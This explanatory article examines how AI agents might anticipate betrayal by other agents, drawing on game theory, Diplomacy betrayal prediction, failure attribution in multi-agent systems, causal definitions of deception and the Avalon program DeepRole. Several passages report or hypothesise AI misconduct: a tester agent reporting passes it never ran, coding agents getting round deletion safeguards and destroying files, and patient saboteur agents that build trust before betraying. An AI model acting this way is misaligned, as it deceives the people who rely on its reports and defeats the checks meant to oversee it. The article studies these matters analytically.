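# Whether AI systems can anticipate betrayal by other agents, and what that means for cooperation

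## What it means for an AI system to expect betrayal

An AI system anticipates betrayal when it works out, before any harm happens, that an agent it depends on is likely to let it down on purpose. The question comes up wherever agents divide work. Suppose one software agent writes a program and another tests it before release. The writer relies on the tester to run the full set of tests and report what fails. But the tester is scored on speed, so it can gain by reporting a pass without running anything. A writer that anticipates this can ask for the test logs or run a few tests itself, while one that doesn't may release broken code. A writer that expects betrayal from every tester, including honest ones, will waste time checking good work.

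The agents can be of two kinds. A trained game-playing agent is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into a move. It learns its rule for choosing moves, called its policy, by playing a game many times while a training procedure strengthens the choices that led to reward. Much of its wariness is therefore already in its numerical parameters when a match begins. A language-model agent is a large language model (software trained to continue text) that acts over many steps, using tools and messages. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that developers rarely retrain such a model for each partner it meets, so it has to adapt from the record of the current interaction.

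### Betrayal and its look-alikes

Betrayal means harming a party that relied on you and had reason to, because of a promise or a record of cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the philosopher Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed "or at least let down", while plain reliance can only be disappointed. An owner is disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but nobody would say the clock had betrayed him. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the later literature for omitting Baier's middle case, the let-down that falls short of betrayal. The category is worth keeping because a partner who tries and fails seems to belong in it.

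The encyclopedia also distinguishes between relying on someone's competence and relying on their willingness. A tester that runs an outdated set of tests in good faith fails in competence, which is an honest error. If it promised a full run and reported a pass without doing one, it failed in willingness, and that is betrayal. Sabotage is deliberately spoiling shared work while appearing to contribute to it, as when the tester slips a fault into the program and keeps filing tidy reports. Defection, a term from game theory, has the fewest conditions of the four. It means the move that gains at the partner's expense, whether or not anybody promised anything.

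All of these can look the same from outside. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) faced this problem in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, a study of Diplomacy, a war game in which seven players negotiate, mostly in private, and then submit their orders simultaneously. They needed a rule that a computer could apply, so they counted a friendship as established after at least two consecutive and reciprocated acts of support, spread over at least three seasons of game time, and as betrayed if it ended in at least two hostile acts. They did not count it as hostile when two players sent units into the same empty territory. This looks like a clash, but allies sometimes arrange it to keep the territory empty, a move players call "bouncing".

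The damage a software agent does may not show whether anyone intended it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to somebody else's service and slows it down for every other user. The operator meant no harm, but the provider sees only the traffic, which could look the same in a deliberate attack. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected 698 incidents that users had posted online between October 2025 and March 2026, including some in which coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. An agent that had merely misread its instructions could cause the same loss. The paper reserves the word "scheming" for cases where the agent pursues a wrong goal and also conceals something, which is sensible because concealment is better evidence of intent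 than damage is.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists strip the situation down to one choice. Two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs most often used, the agent's own first and its partner's second, the game looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
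| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form. T is the temptation to defect alone (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many authors add that R must be at least (T + S)/2, here 2.5, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

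Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who each reason correctly end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. Defecting against a partner who cooperates is a betrayal only if the two had agreed beforehand to cooperate, but the numbers in the table are the same with or without that agreement.

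In a single round, a player that cares only about its own payoff has no use for a forecast of its partner's move, since it should defect either way. A forecast becomes useful when it can change what the agent should do. The encyclopedia describes an "optional" version of the game in which either player may walk away, which leaves both with a fixed payoff between P and R. Suppose that payoff is 2. An agent that expects defection should leave, because staying would give it only 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. An agent that intends to cooperate, and thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, gets 3p on average by staying, so it should stay only if p is above two thirds. Repeated play also makes forecasts useful, since a move now can change what the partner does later.

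### Foreseeing a betrayal and finding one afterwards

Anticipating a betrayal means judging it likely while there is still time to act, whereas detecting one means establishing afterwards that it happened. In Diplomacy, betrayal is easy to detect because the orders are on record. Niculae and colleagues tried the harder task of anticipating it. They took only the messages that two allies had exchanged before their last friendly act, measured features such as politeness, positive sentiment and talk of future plans, and trained a simple statistical classifier to predict which friendships would end in betrayal. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance.

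The victims themselves scored no better than chance, but this is very weak evidence of how well people anticipate betrayal. A player who had seen the attack coming would not have offered that last act of support, so the case would not have entered the data. The classifier's small edge is more interesting, and its makers did not expect a large one to be possible. They argue that if people had a reliable way to spot betrayal, they would avoid it, and few betrayals would remain to be detected.

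It is also hard to work out afterwards which agent in a team caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of language-model agents and labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best of their automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, did much better by first turning each log into a map of which agent's output fed into whose. Using Claude Opus 5, they identified the agent in 71% of cases and the step in 55% on the machine-generated part of the same collection, and in 64% and 29% on the hand-built part. Some of the remaining error may not be error, since *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent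 Systems* (2026) argues that competent annotators can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure. None of these scores measures whether the agent meant to cause the failure.

### Three claims about an agent that expects betrayal

People who foresee a betrayal often do it by thinking about what the other person wants and knows. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees, named this ability "theory of mind". They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly and because they help to predict behaviour. First-order theory of mind covers another's thoughts and wishes, as when a writer thinks that a tester wants to finish early. Higher-order theory of mind covers thoughts about thoughts, as when the writer thinks that the tester thinks that the writer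 won't check. An agent's depth of reasoning is the number of such layers it can handle.

It is tempting to go straight from "this system guards against betrayal" to "this system has a theory of mind". At least three different claims are in play:

1. The behavioural claim: the agent acts as if it expected betrayal.
2. The accuracy claim: the agent predicts correctly which partners will betray it, and when.
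3. The belief claim: the agent holds beliefs about what is going on in other minds.

An agent can satisfy the behavioural claim without being accurate. The writer that checks every tester, for example, acts on an expectation that is usually wrong. An agent can also predict accurately and fail to act on its predictions. Riemer and colleagues had language models play rock, paper, scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same move every time. When asked to predict that move, the largest Llama 2 model was right 96.8% of the time. But with 1 point for a win and minus 1 for a loss, its own play fell short of the best possible score by 0.97 points a round, about the same as picking at random. If it had played the move that beat each of its predictions, it would have fallen short by 0.05. Riemer and colleagues call the predicting "literal" theory of mind and the adapting "functional"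 theory of mind, and a model can clearly have the first without much of the second. Those were open models from 2023, and what newer ones understand is disputed, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes models' predictions about others as a poor guide to what the models then do.

Accurate prediction doesn't establish the belief claim either. As Riemer and colleagues note, a system could predict another agent perfectly without any description of that agent's mental state, by using something that happens to correlate with what the agent is considering.

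Biologists have faced a similar question about scrub-jays, which hide food and, if another bird was watching, often come back in private to move it, as if they expected a theft. In *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) built a computer model in which stress and the memory lapses it causes produce the same pattern, without the birds anticipating theft. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* reports experimental evidence against that explanation. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* recounts a finding that only jays that have stolen food themselves re-hide it after another bird has watched them. This seems to suggest that they expect other birds to steal as they did, but *After 150 years of watching* observes that the mind-reading and learned-habit explanations both rest on the same general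 experience in the birds' past. After decades of observation, the two sides agree on what the jays do but still disagree about why.

### Testing the expectation without opening the mind

With software one can at least run the experiment that the jays don't allow: rewind the agent, tell it something it didn't know, and see whether it acts differently. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, a paper from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, made that idea precise. A structural causal game is a diagram of the facts, decisions and payoffs in a situation, with arrows for what influences what, so that one can work out what an agent would have done had it seen something else. Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently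 had it known it to be false. An agent intends an effect if bringing it about was the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen otherwise had the effect already been in place. Then an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition when

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe it.

One example is a war game between S and T. S has a type, which S can see and T can't: strong with probability 0.9, weak otherwise. S either defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S gets 2 points for escaping attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. At one equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own), S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.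 A weak S earns 2 by defending, but would be attacked and earn only 1 if it retreated. T is right nine times in ten not to attack when it sees S defend. T therefore always acts as though S were strong, though it would attack if it knew S was weak. When S is weak, all three conditions are met, because T holds a false belief that S's bluff was meant to exploit.

Honest error is not deception, even when it leaves the listener just as wrong as a lie would. If one submarine crew sends another the true position of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the sender did not intend the false belief that results. Similarly, a tennis umpire who miscalls a ball believes the call is correct.

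The same method can test whether an agent expects betrayal if "strong" and "weak" are replaced with "honest partner" and "saboteur". An evaluator runs the agent with its partner's type hidden, then again with the type revealed. The behavioural claim holds if the agent acts in the first run as it does with a known saboteur, and differently from how it acts with a known honest partner. Repeating this over many partners, and comparing how the agent treats each one with that partner's actual type, gives evidence about the accuracy claim. Neither test requires a claim about the agent's inner life. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), which uses definitions of this kind, states that they refer only to behaviour.

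The test also shows why a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is a poor way to detect suspicion. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would defect even if it were certain that its partner would cooperate, so by the second half of the definition, its defection reveals nothing about what it expects its partner to do. Walking away from the optional version does give some evidence of suspicion, provided the agent would have stayed had it known that its partner would cooperate.

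Defining belief this way has drawbacks. In the war game, S can see its own type, yet because it defends regardless, it counts as having no belief that it is strong. T counts as believing that S is strong even though a person in its place would say only "probably". Ward and colleagues concede that a graded measure might be more precise, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions. Language models' behaviour can also be ambiguous. If a model carries on as before after a prompt reveals that its partner is a saboteur, it may have been wary all along, or it may have registered this but failed to act on it, as the Llama models did with their opponent's next move.

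## Forecasting betrayal from incentives and past conduct

An agent can form an expectation about a partner from the partner's incentives and past conduct. Incentives come first because the agent can examine them before the partner acts. For example, if a tester is scored only on speed, the writer has reason to be cautious before the tester runs any tests.

### How much the future has to matter

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested partner defects no matter what it expects the agent to do. Repetition changes this because the agent can punish a defection in later rounds. The harshest way is to cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect in every later round. If the agent follows this rule and the partner knows it, whether the partner cooperates depends on how much it cares about later rounds.

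Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the partner gives to a payoff one round away, compared with the same payoff now. A payoff two rounds away gets a weight of w², and so on. The weight can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be another round at all, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it makes little mathematical difference which. A partner that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth

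R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A partner that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A partner with a weight of 0.8 on future payoffs expects 15 points from cooperating and 9 from defecting, so it cooperates. A partner with a weight of 0.2 expects 3.75 from cooperating and 5.25 from defecting, so it defects. Below the threshold, no threat of future defection can keep the partner cooperating, because permanent defection is the worst the agent can do to it.

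The same arithmetic shows when a reliable partner is likely to turn. With a weight of 0.8, a partner that betrays loses 2 points in every later round, which is worth 8 points today. It therefore cooperates as long as betrayal brings no more than 8 extra points in the current round. If the temptation payoff were 12 instead of 5 for a single round, the extra gain would be 9 and the partner would defect, even though it had cooperated in every round before.

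Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) studies the same problem from the betrayer's side. A double agent or a cracked code usually loses its value once used, so its owner has to decide when to use it. In Axelrod's model, the best rule is to wait until the stakes pass a certain level. He inferred that leaders may be overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes get large. If betrayers wait for high stakes, a forecaster's record of correct predictions at low stakes gives little evidence about what an opponent will do when the stakes are high.

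A partner that passes the threshold may still be untrustworthy. If it expects the agent to defect from the start, its best choice is to defect too, however patient it is. Suppose the partner thinks that the agent either follows the punish-forever rule or always defects. At a weight of 0.6, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner thinks the probability that the agent follows the punish-forever rule is at least one half. At 0.8, a probability of one in seven is enough. The further the weight is above the threshold, the more the partner can doubt the agent and still do best to cooperate.

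This margin seems to strongly affect how often people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. Most of these subjects played prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with a known probability. The survey's statistical model gives predicted rates of first-round cooperation for payoffs whose threshold is one third. With a 10.5% chance of another round, the predicted rate was 49% in people's first game and 20% in their fifteenth. With an 89.5% chance, it was 62% in the first game and 81% in the fifteenth.

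With experience, people played more as the theory predicts, but about one in five still cooperated where they couldn't gain from it, and a similar share defected where mutual cooperation could have lasted. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only where it is very robust to uncertainty about what the other player will do. An agent that forecasts from incentives alone should expect to be wrong about human partners roughly one time in five.

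### A known last round

Now suppose both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Both can work this out in round nine, so they know that nothing they do then will change round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The players defect throughout and finish with 10 points each, when they could have had 30. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

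The players don't need to know exactly how long the game will last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument that an upper limit is enough if it is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. A shopkeeper can't make more than one sale a second and won't live a thousand years, so he and a customer can be sure of fewer than a trillion transactions. In principle, their trade should therefore collapse on the first day. The encyclopedia finds this implausible, because each would have to calculate the precise day on which future trade stops being worth protecting and expect the other to have done the same.

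People betray more often as a known end approaches, but cooperation doesn't collapse all the way back to the first round. In the experiments that Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) analysed, subjects came to cooperate until some threshold round, as long as their partner did too. Among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as subjects gained experience. An agent facing a known deadline should therefore expect betrayal near the end, and sooner from a partner who has played many such games.

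Backward induction also depends on certainty that is hard to come by. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds already makes cooperation possible. Doubt about the partner can have the same effect. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, supposed that the agent gives a small probability q to its partner being a committed cooperator of a particular kind, one that can only play tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. With probability 1 − q the partner is an ordinary self-interested player. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

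1. A tit-for-tat player never defects against somebody who has just cooperated. A self-interested partner that does so gives itself away, and from then on backward induction applies and both players defect to the end. Its reward for the betrayal is therefore one temptation payoff and nothing more.
2. If the partner imitates tit for tat instead, the agent stays in doubt.
3. An agent in doubt has a reason to cooperate. With n rounds left, it can cooperate until the partner first defects. This earns the reward in all n rounds if the partner is committed, and costs one sucker's payoff if it isn't.
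4. The value of keeping up the imitation therefore grows with the number of rounds left, while the value of dropping it doesn't. If enough rounds remain, every self-interested partner imitates the committed one.

The number of rounds in which anybody defects then has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and write a for the temptation and b for the sucker's payoff. A self-interested partner is sure to imitate tit for tat while more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become a = 2 and b = −0.5, so the bound is 6/q + 2. If q is 5%, the bound is 122 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the self-interested partner behaves exactly like a committed one for at least the first 878. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds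 aren't tight, so the imitation may well last longer.

Even though the agent is 95% sure that its partner is only pretending to be cooperative and will probably betray it near the end, it still does well to cooperate today. In the meantime, it learns nothing about whether the partner is pretending, because the partner would act the same way in either case.

The result depends on what the agent is unsure about. It would not hold if the agent suspected its partner of always cooperating instead of playing tit for tat, since a player who always cooperates gives others no reason to cooperate. Kreps and colleagues also considered the milder possibility that a player might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. In that version, each player must think the other might have this preference, and even then constant defection remains a possible equilibrium. Andreoni and Miller tested the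 tit-for-tat model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

### Learning from failures

Once a partner has a record, the agent can revise its expectation with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose that 5% of partners are saboteurs. Honest work fails 10% of the time through bad luck or error, while sabotaged work fails 40% of the time. The agent sees only whether each job fails. Out of 1,000 partners, the numbers to be expected are:

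| Failures in a row | Saboteurs with this record | Honest partners with this record | Probability of a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no jobs yet) | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 1 | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| 2 | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |

A saboteur is four times as likely to fail as an honest partner, but after one failure the agent is still 83% sure that its partner is honest, because honest partners are so much more common. After three failures, the partner is more likely to be a saboteur. Working with odds gives the same figures more quickly. The odds that the partner is a saboteur start at 1 to 19, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.1, or 4. Each success multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, so it takes between three and four successes to offset one failure.

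How the agent should act on these numbers depends on the stakes. In the optional prisoner's dilemma, where walking away was worth 2 points, staying was the better choice only if the partner's probability of cooperating was above two thirds. If honest partners always cooperate and saboteurs always defect, the agent should stay after one failure and leave after two. But more than half of the partners it leaves at that point will be honest, and in a team such false alarms do harm of their own.

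The calculation also assumes that each failure is independent evidence. If a broken server caused all three, they are only slightly stronger evidence than one failure, and an agent that multiplies the odds by 4 for each will judge an honest partner to be dishonest.

### Saboteurs with clean records

The example gets much harder if the saboteur is patient. Suppose it works honestly, failing 10% of the time like everyone else, until the one job that matters. Each failure now multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.1 and each success by 0.9/0.9, both equal to 1, so the probability of a saboteur stays at 5% however many of these jobs the agent has seen. The agent's reasoning is correct, but the record contains no information about whether the worker is a saboteur.

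Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) describe the case in which a record does help. When observers think an opportunist would quite likely break its word, they consider a player who keeps its word more likely to be honest. A kept promise is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest partner would probably have broken it, so an agent learns very little from promises that are easy to keep.

In practice there may be saboteurs of both kinds. Suppose half of the 5% are careless and fail 40% of the time, while the other half are patient. A long run of successes almost rules out the careless ones, which lowers the probability of a saboteur from 5% to about 2.6%. Further successes can't lower it any more, because the record doesn't distinguish patient saboteurs from honest partners.

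Rare betrayals are nearly as hard to learn about. A partner that spoils one job in a hundred, and whose other work never fails, has about a 60% chance of completing fifty jobs without spoiling any. Even if honest partners never failed, fifty clean jobs would lower the probability that a partner is such a saboteur from 5% to only about 3%.

Economists have long expected self-interested people to build trust before betraying it. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from the common observation that players may try early on to acquire a reputation for being tough or benevolent. In the models of *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an agent with uncertain motives becomes credible by consistently providing accurate information or useful services, and can sometimes gain by exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that agents in this literature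 typically build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys trust from then on. *Le Bureau des Légendes* models two rival agencies that each force the same spy to work for them. The arrangement can last for a while, but it inevitably collapses because of what the agencies learn and because the end of the game is approaching.

In the Diplomacy data, betrayal seems only somewhat less likely after a long record of cooperation. Niculae and colleagues found that a two-season friendship had a 35% chance of ending, while pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more still had a 23% chance of betrayal. Some of this decline may come from unreliable allies dropping out early, and screening out such allies is the part of the problem that a record can solve.

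In messages sent before a betrayal, eventual betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in comparable friendships that lasted, and they were somewhat more polite than their victims. Niculae and colleagues speculate that the betrayers were overcompensating. The victims used more words about future plans than the betrayers did, which fits the repeated-game calculation, because a player who intends to end the alliance next season has no future with that ally to plan for. An agent might therefore learn more from whether a partner makes plans whose benefits come later than from how friendly it is, at least until partners notice this and start talking about the future deliberately.

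### Honest mistakes and forgiveness

The agent can also make the opposite error and mistake an accident for betrayal. Tit for tat, which won both of the repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran on computers around 1980, shows how much this can lower payoffs. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting. Further mistakes can end this cycle or turn it into mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their average payoff in a long game approaches (R + P + S + T)/4, the same as if both chose at random. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 2.25, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. This holds even if mistakes are very rare, as long as the game is long enough.

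A common remedy is to forgive some defections. If the agent forgives with probability g, how large can g be before partners start to take advantage? There are two ways to exploit it:

- A partner can cheat once and then go back to cooperating. It gains T − R, or 2 points, in the first round. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the partner R − S, or 3 points. Cheating doesn't pay if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most one third.
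- A partner can also defect in every round. It then gets 5 points whenever the agent forgives and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 5g + (1 − g). This is no better than the 3 points from cooperating if g is at most one half.

The agent has to guard against both, so it should forgive at most a third of defections. This agrees with a general formula by the researcher Per Molander, which takes the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). (The encyclopedia prints the formula but gives 25% for these payoffs, which seems to be a slip.)

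Forgiveness helps only while errors are uncommon. As the error rate approaches one half, a partner's moves become random, so the best reply is to defect every time.

Another remedy is to consider more than the last move. In a later tournament, where each move had a 10% chance of being altered, tit for tat came sixth out of 21. A variant that retaliates only after two defections in a row ranked higher, as did two versions of Downing, a program that estimates from the game so far how the opponent responds to its moves. Downing had ranked near the bottom third in Axelrod's original tournaments. An agent that uses Bayes' rule has a similar advantage over tit for tat. One failure raises its estimated probability of betrayal from 5% to 17%, whereas tit for tat retaliates after every defection as if it were deliberate.

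Fudenberg and colleagues show that a player who makes promises before knowing what will be feasible may expect its reputation to decline, even if it keeps its promises whenever it can. An agent that can find out why a promise was broken is better placed to forecast betrayal than one that only counts broken promises.

### DeepRole: inferring who the spies are

In the examples above, somebody had to supply the figure of 40% for how often a saboteur's work fails. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that calculated such figures itself. It was built to play *The Resistance: Avalon*, a game in which some players secretly work against the group and the rest must find them.

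In the five-player version, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know each other, and one Resistance member, called Merlin, also knows who they are. The other two Resistance members know only their own roles. In each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and everyone votes publicly on the proposal. If a majority approves, each person on the mission secretly votes for it to succeed or fail. Resistance members must vote for success, but spies can vote either way, and a single vote to fail makes the mission fail. The players then learn how many people voted to fail, but not who. The spies win if three missions fail, or if three succeed but a spy called the Assassin then identifies Merlin. Otherwise, the Resistance wins.

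There are 60 ways to assign the roles: ten possible pairs of spies, three choices of Merlin among the others and two choices of Assassin between the spies. DeepRole starts with equal belief in each. After every event it updates its belief in each assignment in proportion to

prior belief × (0 if the assignment is impossible, otherwise 1) × the probability that every player would have acted as it did, given those roles.

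It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The middle factor is plain deduction. Suppose two players go on a mission and it fails with a single vote for failure. At least one of them must be a spy, which rules out three of the ten possible pairs of spies and leaves 42 of the 60 assignments. The last factor can't do this alone, because DeepRole calculates it for one player at a time. If both players are in the Resistance, each would certainly have voted for success, so the calculation doesn't count against either of them, even though together they can't have produced a failure.

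The last factor corresponds to the 40% and 10% in the Bayesian example. DeepRole gets these probabilities by working out how a player in each role would want to act. It uses a method called counterfactual regret minimization, simulating part of the game many times with itself in every seat and giving more weight after each pass to the actions that would have done better. Because the whole game is too large to simulate, 45 small neural networks estimate how good a position is at the points where the simulation stops. The researchers trained these networks without human games, using positions that the program had solved itself, working backwards from the end of the game. If a spy would benefit from letting the first mission succeed to keep its cover, the calculation can account for that, so DeepRole won't treat a successful mission as proof of innocence.

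Combining incentives and past conduct in one forecast partly addresses the problem of a saboteur who waits before betraying. Avalon makes the problem easier because a spy can't wait indefinitely. A spy who never sabotages a mission lets the Resistance complete three, and must then rely on the Assassin to guess who Merlin is. A software agent waiting for one valuable job may have no such deadline.

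DeepRole played on a public website with people who knew which players were programs. It neither read nor wrote chat messages, so it inferred what it could about the other players from their proposals, their votes and the mission results. At a table with four humans, it won 60.0% of its games, while a human in the same seat won 48.1%. The lead is encouraging, but DeepRole played only 80 of these games. In the 37 games it played as a member of the Resistance, the side that has to find the spies, it won 51.4%, compared with 40.3% for a human.

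Games with four copies of DeepRole provide firmer evidence. In the fifth seat, another copy won 46.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for humans, who played 1,451 games. When the fifth player was a member of the Resistance, the copy won 34.4% of the time and humans won 25.6%. Part of this gap may arise because the copies interpreted one another's play better than a stranger's. The deduction step also seems to help, since a reduced version of the program was weaker without it in contests between versions.

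Serrino and colleagues could also check the accuracy of DeepRole's beliefs by reading them directly. When it played for the Resistance with four humans and three missions succeeded, the probability it gave to the true pair of spies rose quickly towards 1. When three missions failed, it often had not identified the spies. Its beliefs became more accurate over the course of a game even when it only watched humans play. This kind of inference could work against the Resistance too. One human playing Merlin kept proposing missions without any spies, which only someone with secret knowledge could do so reliably, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, identified him as Merlin.

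The method's main weakness is that DeepRole judges a human's vote by how likely DeepRole itself would have been to cast the same vote in each role. A person who plays a spy differently, or who is an erratic member of the Resistance, can mislead it. Counterfactual regret minimization also does not guarantee an equilibrium in games with more than two players, so the calculated behaviour of a spy may not be the best a spy could do. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) later took a more principled approach, treating such games as contests between two sides with opposite interests, and applied it to Avalon, where the calculation is much simpler with six players or fewer.

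## Bluff, double bluff and reasoning about another's reasoning

Betrayal is harder to predict when the partner knows it is being predicted and adjusts its behavior accordingly. In the simplest case, a sender plans to attack either the north or the south of a coast, and first sends the receiver a message naming one of them. The receiver can defend only one place. The sender wins if it attacks the undefended place, and otherwise the receiver wins. Shared work can have the same structure. For example, a saboteur has spoiled one of two modules of a program, a reviewer has time to inspect only one, and the saboteur recommends which.

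What the players do depends on how many steps each of them reasons. Some researchers number the levels from −1, for a player that doesn't think about its opponent at all:

| Level | Player | Expects | After the message "north" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Sender | Nothing in particular | Attacks north, as announced |
| 0 | Receiver | A truthful sender | Defends north |
| 1 | Sender | A receiver who believes the message | Attacks south |
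| 2 | Receiver | A sender who lies | Defends south |
| 3 | Sender | A receiver who inverts the message | Attacks north |
| 4 | Receiver | A sender who double-bluffs | Defends north |

The level 3 sender is double-bluffing, which means telling the truth to someone who expects a lie. Its statement would pass a fact-check, but the sender is still deceptive by Ward and colleagues' definition, because the receiver acts on a false belief that the sender meant to cause.

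A level 4 receiver believes the message, as the credulous receiver did, and a level 5 sender would lie again, so the pattern repeats every four levels. An observer who sees a receiver believe one message therefore can't tell whether the receiver is naive or reasoning many levels deep. The deeper player doesn't always win. Each player beats an opponent exactly one level below it, but a level 3 sender loses to a level 0 receiver because it tells the truth to a receiver that believes it. A level 2 receiver loses to a plainly honest sender because it disbelieves a true message. This is the simplest form of over-suspicion, in which the receiver treats an honest agent as hostile because it overestimates the agent's guile.

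### What an enemy's message is worth

Either player can stop trying to out-reason the other and choose at random instead. The sender can toss one coin to decide where to attack and another to decide which place to name. The message "north" then precedes a northern attack half the time, so the receiver can't do better than guess, however well it reasons. The receiver can protect itself by choosing at random which place to defend.

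When the players' interests are fully opposed, the message is useless to the receiver in every equilibrium. Suppose 60% of the attacks announced as "north" really came in the north. The receiver would defend north whenever it heard "north". The sender would then win every time by saying "north" and attacking south, so the 60% would not last. Only at 50% does neither side gain by changing. An agent that faces a perfectly rational enemy can therefore ignore what the enemy says about its plans. A sender that shares the receiver's interests has a reason to tell the truth, because it wants the receiver to understand.

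Yet enemies do deceive one another. Before landing in Normandy in 1944, the Allies led the German command to expect them at Calais, which would have been pointless if nobody paid attention to such signals. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) cites the economist Vincent Crawford's (2003) analysis of this deception. His analysis allows for deception by assuming that some players reason only a few steps, and that fully rational players know this and respond to it.

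In a simplified version, some senders always tell the truth and some receivers always believe what they hear. The other players are strategic and know how common each type is.

- Say 20% of senders are truthful and 60% of receivers are credulous. Strategic senders lie, and they win 60% of the time. Strategic receivers know that 80% of messages are false, so they do the opposite of what a message suggests. The strategic players exploit the simple ones without being easy to fool themselves.
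- Now say only 20% of receivers are credulous. If every strategic sender lied, every strategic receiver would invert the message and lies would succeed only 20% of the time. Both groups have to mix. Strategic senders tell the truth three eighths of the time, which makes half of all messages true, and strategic receivers believe three eighths of the time. Credulous receivers now guess right as often as anyone else, because the mixing protects them.
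- If 60% of senders are truthful, even a strategic receiver does best to believe the message, and a strategic sender's lie succeeds every time.

Crawford's own model is more complex: the targets differ in value, and some simple players lie out of habit. But there too, the rational players exploit the others in some cases and protect everyone by mixing their strategies in others.

People are probably more credulous than strategic, at least in everyday dealings. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* reviews research finding that humans are generally poor at detecting deception, and a theory that they assume others tell the truth. It also describes some people who tell the truth and others who lie regardless of the consequences. A sender rarely needs more than a plain lie to deceive such people.

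### How often to bluff

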